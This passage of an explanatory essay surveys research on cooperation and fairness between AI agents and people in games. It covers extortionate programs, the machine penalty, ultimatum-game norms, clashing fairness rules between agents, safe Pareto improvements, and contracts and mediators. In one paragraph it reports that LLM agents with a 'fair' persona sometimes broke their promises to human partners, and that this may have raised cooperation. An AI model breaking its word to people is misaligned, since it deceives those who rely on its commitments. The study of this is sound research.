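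Neither disclosure nor a longer game was enough alone. Without disclosure, cooperation with the extortionate program fell over the 500 rounds. With disclosure but only 60 rounds, students still cooperated more with the generous program. The generous program earned no more than the extortionate one, however, because it bears most of the loss when its partner defects.

People sometimes extort each other successfully too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of 29 players who had more power than their partners behaved like extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the other powerful players, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort in several kinds of game but succeed only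 where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

### Are people as fair to machines?

The students who knew about the program may have minded its larger share less because it went to a machine. People also cooperate less with AI agents than with humans when they benefit from doing so, even though they expect the agents to be as cooperative as humans, according to *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared those results from 604 people in the United States with new ones from 600 people in Japan.

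Each participant played one round of either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could stop with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
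| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The trust game gives the clearer evidence. Second players chose after their partner had cooperated, so the Americans who took the 100 points from an AI agent weren't protecting themselves or punishing anyone. They also weren't generally reluctant to deal with machines, since first players in the United States trusted AI agents about as often as people (78% and 74%). On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants. In Japan, the differences between people and AI agents were not statistically significant.

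Researchers call this lower cooperation the machine penalty. It also appeared in the repeated games of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, where people cooperated less with S++ if they believed it was a program. In the 500-round games, disclosure had the opposite effect, and people cooperated more with an extortionate partner when told it was a program. The two findings are compatible if the label makes people care less about what their partner gets. They would then have less reason to be kind to a machine that offers an equal split, but also less reason to give up some of their own payoff to keep an extortionate machine's payoff down. The wording is a second reason to expect a difference, because "fixed computer program" suggests that resistance is pointless, while S++ could change its behaviour.

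### Offers made by language models

The ultimatum game varies the split directly. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Both can see the proposed split, so responders are unlikely to reject it because they misunderstand it.

Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that people demand more when a language model makes the offer, and Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people reject unfavourable offers from an AI system more often than the same offers from a person (both cited in Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*). If people simply cared less about machines' payoffs, they should do the reverse and accept worse offers from machines.

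Niszczota and Antoniou then tested whether people apply different norms to these offers. They asked participants to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was, and paid a bonus for matching the most common answer. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated all 11 ways to divide £10 in whole pounds when the recipient can't refuse. They rated the equal split highest whether a person or a language model acting for a person proposed it. But they rated the language model's choice lower than the person's in 8 of the 11 cases, including the equal split, where the difference was 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

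In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. For offers below half, their ratings didn't differ significantly between offers from a person and offers from a language model. But they found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a language model. This is hard to explain as punishment of greedy machines, and may reflect a dislike of letting machines make such decisions at all. Participants also rated a rejection no less appropriate when a language model made it for a person than when the person made it. So they didn't object in principle to a machine turning down a bad deal for its owner, although they were only judging these refusals and lost no money from them.

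### Equal targets and conversation

An agent that aims for an equal split can still fail to get people to cooperate, and giving them more than an equal share doesn't necessarily help. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) paired people with language models that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. The 1,152 participants knew whether their partner was a machine. They exchanged messages with their partner before each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and changed partners after it.

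People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, and also less with the cooperative agents, even though those almost always cooperated. Distrust is not a good explanation, because participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people. Some participants expected people to exploit such agents, while others expected people to reciprocate. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and Wang, Song and colleagues link this to higher cooperation. The link is weak evidence that breaking promises increases cooperation, because the agents also differed in their messages and in how often they reached agreements.

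Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied repeated play with the language model GPT-5.2. Their 234 participants played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a 0.8 probability of continuing after every round. Each player got 30 points for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got 0. Permanent punishment can sustain cooperation at discount factors of 0.35 or higher. Everyone who played with the model knew it was an AI.

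| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | about 77% | 69% |

One conversation before the game was enough. The model cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games in every condition and rarely defected first, so there was little cooperation to restore in later conversations. Among participants who could chat before every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation with the model and tit-for-tat with a person.

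This experiment found no machine penalty when people could talk. It can't show whether there was one when they couldn't, because Anwar and Georgalos didn't test human pairs without chat. The participants with human partners also came from a different university and had less time to chat, so the exact gap between people and the model is uncertain. But the effect of conversation is too large to dismiss, and it agrees with the studies of S#, in which messages doubled cooperation.

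### Reasons for refusing

A person who turns down a profitable arrangement may not realise that it is profitable. This is a serious possibility with zero-determinant programs, which randomise, so a person has to infer the average benefit of cooperation from many rounds. In the 500-round games with disclosure, cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, which suggests learning. Similarly, mutual cooperation in the silent games with GPT-5.2 rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Inequality can't explain the early failures with GPT-5.2, because the model was offering an equal split.

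Slow learning doesn't explain everything, though. The students who didn't know about the program also had 500 rounds to learn, the same payoffs and the same program, yet they cooperated less over time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who answer defection with defection may never find out that cooperation pays. If so, disclosure could help by making people more willing to experiment, even if it didn't change their sense of fairness.

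Dislike of inequality is another motive. More than half of Hilbe and colleagues' participants reported that equality had affected their decisions. Refusing to cooperate reduced the gap effectively. A student who cooperated with the strongly extortionate program in 10 percentage points fewer rounds lost 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. The best evidence on the split itself probably comes from comparing the two extortionate programs, since both opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection. The mild one achieved 47% of its highest possible advantage and the strong one only 34%. With about 15 students in each group, this is suggestive at most.

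Students who knew about the program accepted about 1.65 points per round while it got 2.94. Disclosure shouldn't have mattered if people disliked unequal payoffs regardless of who received them. Either students didn't count the program's points as real gains, or they had refused in the other conditions because of what they thought a human partner was trying to do.

The evidence on whether people punish intentions is mixed. People who knew that a fixed program was extorting them resisted less, which fits the idea that refusing is a way to punish a deliberate choice. But in ultimatum games, people reject unfair offers more often when they come from AI systems, though a machine might be expected to have fewer intentions for them to punish. Responders may blame whoever used a language model to bargain. Niszczota and Antoniou raise this possibility, noting that people may use machines to avoid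 the blame for a low offer. The ratings in their study don't confirm it, because participants found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than one from a person.

People may also refuse in order to get a better deal later, even if they aren't angry and don't care about equality. Press and Dyson compare extortion to an ultimatum game when the victim believes that the extortioner can change strategy. Suppose a person refuses strong extortion by always defecting, and the partner eventually gives in and cooperates fully. The person gets 1 per round until the partner gives in and 3 per round afterwards, whereas accepting the extortion would earn 1.91 per round throughout. In a game of 60 rounds, refusing earns more if the partner gives in within 32 rounds. If the partner is a fixed program, refusing never earns more.

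Disclosure therefore removes both a selfish reason to refuse and an intention to punish, and the experiments so far can't separate the two. Researchers could separate them by telling everyone that the partner's strategy is fixed, and telling only some of them that a person chose it and will receive the money. If people still refused when they knew a person had chosen the fixed strategy, they couldn't be trying to change the partner's mind.

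Such attempts don't always work on people either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners of human extortioners often defected in response, although full cooperation would have earned them more. The extortioners, who could earn a €10 bonus, were no more likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They would have earned less than generous players without the bonus, but it made extortion profitable, so they had no reason to give in.

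## When two agents compute different targets

Two programs from different designers may use different rules to compute a fair target, and each may have a punishment to enforce its own. In the A/B game, matching on A pays Row 8 and Column 2, matching on B pays Row 2 and Column 4, and a mismatch pays both nothing. Suppose Row's designer chose the Nash bargaining solution and Column's chose the egalitarian one. Row then plans to play A in 38 of every 60 rounds, while Column plans to play it in 17.

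In the best case, all 17 of Column's A rounds fall within Row's 38. The players then match on A in 17 rounds and on B in 22, and they mismatch in the other 21. Their average payoffs are

(17 × 8 + 22 × 2)/60 = 3.0 for Row and (17 × 2 + 22 × 4)/60 = 2.03 for Column.

If both players followed Row's target, Row would get 5.80 and Column 2.73. If both followed Column's, Row would get 3.70 and Column 3.43. When each follows its own target, both do worse than in either of these cases. If their schedules also put the A rounds in unrelated places, the players match less often, and Row averages only 1.96 and Column 1.41.

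Punishment makes this worse, because an agent that punishes every departure from its schedule will treat the first mismatch as cheating. Row and Column then both switch to the randomised strategies that hold each other to their minimax values, and they earn the threat point, (1.6, 1.33). Neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, because these strategies are also the game's randomised equilibrium. If the punishments were fixed instead of random, Row would play A forever, Column would play B forever, and both would get nothing.

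The designers' choice of rule is therefore a game of its own, shown here for agents that punish permanently.

| | Column enforces egalitarian | Column enforces Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Row enforces egalitarian | 3.70, 3.43 | 1.6, 1.33 |
| Row enforces Nash | 1.6, 1.33 | 5.80, 2.73 |

Each strategy is in equilibrium with a partner that uses the same rule. Row's Nash strategy and Column's egalitarian strategy are not in equilibrium with each other, because Row would gain 2.1 per round by switching rules and Column would gain 1.4. The table is another Battle of the Sexes, so the designers face the same kind of coordination problem in choosing a rule that their agents were built to solve.

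Learning may not resolve this mismatch. Kang proves that agents who learn each other's strategies and respond well to them come close to some Nash equilibrium, provided their initial beliefs allow for the strategy the partner actually uses. But every shared schedule of A and B rounds is an equilibrium here, and so is permanent mutual punishment, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agents will settle on a shared schedule.

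### Disagreement between trained agents

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in learning agents. They describe fairness rules as welfare functions, which score every outcome so that an agent can aim for the highest score. In a symmetric game, all impartial welfare functions favour the same solution, such as a fair coin toss between the two players' favourite outcomes. In an asymmetric game, they can differ. If players who match their actions receive either (4, 1) or (2, 2), the first outcome has the larger total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and an even mix of the two has the largest product. The researchers call it normative disagreement when agents have trained on incompatible welfare functions.

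Welfare functions still rule out some demands. If the two matches gave payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function would rank the second higher, because it has a smaller total, a wider gap and a lower minimum.

The experiments used four games. The first two, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, have a single obvious form of cooperation. In Coins, players pick up coins of their own or their partner's colour. The third is a repeated version of the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The fourth is a new version of Coins with cooperation coins and disagreement coins. Both players must reach a cooperation coin together, and it pays one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a disagreement coin. The total payoff is largest if the players always go for cooperation coins, but players who care about equality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take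 a disagreement coin.

Some of the agents were versions of amTFT, which cooperates until its partner has gained too much by deviating. Their cooperative policies maximised either the sum of the payoffs or the sum minus a penalty for inequality. Other agents used LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but separate training runs on the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game settled on different efficient outcomes.

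Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins. In the two asymmetric games, their performance dropped slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive agents, which accept a set of welfare functions instead of one. If such an agent finds that its partner is following a different function, it draws a new one from its set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set. The table gives scores in the new version of Coins, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the functions.

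| First agent accepts | Second accepts sum only | Second accepts equality only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two functions score 0.12 in one assignment to the agents and 0.92 when the agents swap them. The likely reason is that in the first case each agent held the function that favoured itself, so the disadvantaged agent took its extra coins and its partner punished it for stealing. In the second case, each held the function that favoured its partner, and an agent can leave a coin alone without harming anyone. Generosity would not help in the A/B game, because Row and Column would still mismatch in at least 21 of 60 rounds if Row aimed for the egalitarian target and Column for the Nash target.

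### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

If both agents are flexible, they resolve the A/B dispute quickly. Suppose each accepts both rules, starts with its favourite, and after every mismatch picks one of the two at random with equal probability. Their random picks match half the time, so they lose two rounds on average, including the first. They are equally likely to end up at either target, so their expected payoffs are 4.75 and 3.08.

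But a flexible agent always gives way to one that accepts only a single rule. If we ignore the few rounds lost at the start, the designers face these payoffs:

| | Column is flexible | Column insists on egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Row is flexible | 4.75, 3.08 | 3.70, 3.43 |
| Row insists on Nash | 5.80, 2.73 | 1.6, 1.33 |

The two designers are playing a game of Chicken. Each would rather build a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, but two stubborn agents punish each other. In the equilibrium where both designers randomise, Row's agent is stubborn with probability 1/5 and Column's with probability 1/3, so one pair in 15 clashes. Stastny and colleagues state that widening an agent's set of rules makes neither player worse off. This holds if the other agent never adapts, but Row loses 1.05 per round by becoming flexible when Column is already flexible.

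An agent can compromise by drawing its favourite rule more often, but this slows agreement with a partner that does the same. If both agents draw their own favourite nine times in ten, they mismatch between five and six times on average before they agree.

No design removes the trade-off entirely. Row's Nash strategy is in equilibrium only if Column can't get more than 2.73 by departing from the Nash schedule. To accommodate an egalitarian Column better, Row would have to let it get more than 2.73 by insisting on the egalitarian target, and Column would then have no reason to accept the Nash target. Stastny and colleagues argue that in asymmetric games generally, there is a limit to how hard to exploit an agent can be while still cooperating well with many kinds of partner.

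### A default rule for everyone

Designers could avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance that all agents use one rule, such as the Nash rule. Row would then get 5.80 and Column 2.73, with no mismatches.

The agents have to agree on more than which rule to use. If Row starts from the optimal threats in Nash's later theory and Column starts from minimax values, the same rule leads Row to compute 50 rounds of A and Column to compute 38. Even with their schedules aligned, their payoffs average 5.4 and 1.93, and each player gets less than under either version. If they agree on 38 rounds of A but choose those rounds independently, their payoffs average 3.48 and 1.34. For the egalitarian rule, they would also need to agree on a unit for each player's payoffs.

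Equal turns could serve as a fallback after the first mismatch, since it needs none of this except a convention about who goes first. It gives Row 5 and Column 3, and every other efficient target gives one of them less. Row gets only 3.70 from the egalitarian target, for example, and Column gets only 2.73 from the Nash target. The player who prefers the fallback can trigger it with one deliberate mismatch, and equal turns then becomes the rule the agents actually follow.

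The harder problem is getting designers to accept a default that lowers their payoff. Column's designer gives up 0.70 per round by accepting the Nash rule instead of the egalitarian one. This loss is easier to accept for a designer whose agents will play many games, sometimes in Row's position and sometimes in Column's, than for one who knows that the agent will always be in Column's position.

### Bargaining over the rule itself

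Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can deliberate about which principles to use, for instance by comparing the axioms behind each bargaining solution. Suppose Row and Column agree to use the Nash target in a share *m* of 60-round blocks and the egalitarian target in the rest. Their advantages over the threat point are

2.1 + 2.1*m* for Row and 2.1 − 0.7*m* for Column.

The agents now need a rule for choosing *m*. The egalitarian rule gives *m* = 0 and the Nash rule gives *m* = 1, so each rule selects its original target again. This follows from contraction independence, which both rules satisfy, because both original targets are still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give *m* = 0.6, but the agents would first have to agree to use it.

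Splitting the difference encourages strategic claims. With *m* = 1/2, the players get 4.75 and 3.08. If Row's designer expects such a split, Row's agent can gain by professing the largest-sum rule, which calls for A in every round. Halfway between that and Column's egalitarian target, the players choose A in 64% of rounds and Row gets 5.85, more than the Nash target would have given it. The largest-sum rule is impartial, so requiring impartiality doesn't prevent this. Column can respond by measuring its own payoffs in larger units, which makes the numbers smaller, until the egalitarian rule calls for B in every round. If both go to these extremes, the compromise is equal turns, and neither agent's professed principle influences the result.

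### Improvements without a shared idea of fairness

Another approach leaves the dispute unresolved but makes it less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and let representatives decide what to demand. If both send troops to claim it, they fight a war and each gets a payoff of −3. The countries could instead instruct their representatives to make demands without sending troops, but to treat a clash as if its payoff were still −3. The representatives then have the same incentives as before and should make the same demands. If they clash, there is no war, and each country gets a payoff of 1.

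Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves no player worse off, however the representatives would have played. It assumes that representatives never choose an action when another would do better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete.

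In the desert example, the countries use claims without troops, which their representatives would never have chosen. The A/B game has no such spare options. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that in games like this most earlier kinds of commitment offer no improvement that preserves the structure of the game. If the players can also commit to payments, the A/B game has such an improvement, but only Row gains from it. Matching on A already produces the largest total, 10, so its payoffs must stay at (8, 2). Column's 2 lies between its other payoffs, 0 and 4, so no rescaling can raise one of them without lowering the other. Row's 8 is its highest payoff, so rescaling can raise its lower payoffs towards 8.

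The largest such improvement replaces each payoff *v* of Row's by *v*/3 + 16/3:

| | Column signals A | Column signals B |
|---|---|---|
| Row signals A | 8, 2 | 5.33, 0 |
| Row signals B | 5.33, 0 | 6, 4 |

For example, when both signal B, they both play A and Row pays 2 to Column. If the agents follow their clashing schedules in this new game, Row averages 6.33 instead of 3.0, and Column still gets 2.03.

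The A/B game also shows a weakness in the second assumption. An egalitarian agent doesn't play rescaled games the same way, because its target depends on the units. Dividing Row's payoffs by three moves the egalitarian target onto the Nash target, just as tripling Column's would. Two egalitarian agents would give Column 3.43 in the original game but only 2.73 in the new one. The improvement is therefore not safe for Column unless the agents keep computing their targets from the original payoffs.

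A second scheme by Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoids this problem. The players always play A and use payments to give each other whatever their signals would have earned in the original game. The leftover money goes to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance. The clashing schedules leave an average of 4.97 per round. If the outsider pays that much and the players share it equally, they get 5.48 and 4.52. Both players' payoffs rise by a fixed amount, so no fairness rule that starts from the threat point changes its target. But the scheme needs a buyer who can't influence play, and the players must not learn the price until afterwards, since they could infer from it how the buyer expects them to play.

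### Renegotiating after a clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can read each other's code. In its example, two assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. There is no meeting if they choose different slots. Each may insist on its favourite because it expects the other to yield. A renegotiating program first works out what both programs would do by default. If the result is inefficient and the other program accepts the same improvement, both switch to it. For instance, if they would have chosen different slots, they can both switch to the third.

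The agents could also disagree about the improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's code. The agents then play an outcome that is in both sets. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, each agent is willing to accept an improvement at least up to the point where both get the lowest payoff they could have in any efficient outcome. An agent risks little by accepting this, because its partner gets no more than the partner would have got by conceding completely.

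In the A/B game, complete concession means Row plays B and Column plays A in every round, so this point is (2, 2). Both players do better there than under mutual punishment, which gives (1.6, 1.33). But agents that mismatch with their schedules aligned already earn 3.0 and 2.03, so the guarantee adds nothing for them. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be strengthened in general, since players may fail to get beyond this point even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

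The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where the three work, argues that safe Pareto improvements are unusually robust because agents don't need to agree on what a fair deal is. Its research agenda also lists several ways these improvements could fail. Agents may insist on incompatible improvements, or commit so early that they can't add one later. They may also demand more because they expect a clash to do less damage.

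That last worry is serious in the A/B game. Suppose the safety net raises the clash payoffs in the table of flexible and stubborn agents from (1.6, 1.33) to (2, 2). In the equilibrium where both designers randomise, Row then insists with probability 0.32 instead of 0.20, and Column with probability 0.38 instead of 0.33. The share of pairs that clash rises from 7% to 12%. The safety net therefore slightly lowers both expected payoffs, Row's from 4.40 to 4.35 and Column's from 3.01 to 2.97.

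The Center proposes that an agent take part only if its partner makes the same demands as the partner would without the improvement. Agents that can inspect each other's code could check this for choices the code makes, but they would find it harder to check whether a designer made an agent stubborn because renegotiation was available. The proofs also assume that both sides commit at the same time and that neither expects the other to punish a willingness to renegotiate.

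### Contracts and mediators

Agents that can sign a contract or let a mediator play for them don't need to coordinate round by round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to support cooperation among language models: repeated play with the same partner, reputation among changing partners, mediators that play for every agent that delegates to them, and contracts that attach payments to actions.

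Their theorem covers any joint action that is better for every player than some equilibrium of the one-shot game. With mediators or contracts, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can achieve the payoffs of that joint action. The same holds for repeated play, and for reputation that includes the records of earlier partners, if play is likely enough to continue. The proof uses the familiar threat of returning to the one-shot equilibrium.

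The experiments paired six models from 2024 and 2025 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. Under the last two mechanisms, every model proposed a mediator or contract and voted for the proposals it approved of, and a random draw broke ties. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

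| Mechanism | All models equally common | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The models then accepted the winning contracts even more often. Weaker models sometimes failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts before adaptation.

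These results provide little evidence about disputes over fairness, because full cooperation pays every player the same amount in all four games. Inequality almost never came up in the models' stated reasoning. The theorem doesn't settle such disputes either. In the A/B game, it covers both (8, 2) and (2, 4), because each is better for both players than the randomised equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues also note that bad equilibria remain, including ones in which everyone defects and rejects every contract.

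Voting on mediators would still help Row and Column. If each proposes its own target and votes only for that, a random draw picks one, which avoids mismatches and gives expected payoffs of 4.75 for Row and 3.08 for Column. If they anticipate the draw, Row should propose a target with A in every round and Column one with B in every round, which gives (5, 3) on average. But the loser of such a draw gets only 2 per round and may decide not to delegate.

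*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a less demanding mediator. Players can delegate the action they would have chosen anyway, and those who delegate get at least as much as if none of them had. In two-player games, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly. With the two clashing schedules, such a mediator could replace each of the 21 mismatches with a match. Always choosing A would put the players exactly at the Nash target and always choosing B would put them at the egalitarian one, so whoever programs the mediator's choice decides between the two rules.

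Contracts with payments come closest to removing the dispute. As the comparison of the five rules showed, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all select the same contract if the players can pay each other in a common unit, so agents using different rules from this group would make the same proposal. The contract has A in every round and Row paying Column 2.87, for payoffs of (5.13, 4.87). Agents could still make strategic proposals, since Row would accept anything above 1.6 and Column anything above 1.33. Tewolde and colleagues point out that payments are often impossible, for example when what one player gives up is worth less to the other. Without a common unit, the three rules again select different contracts.
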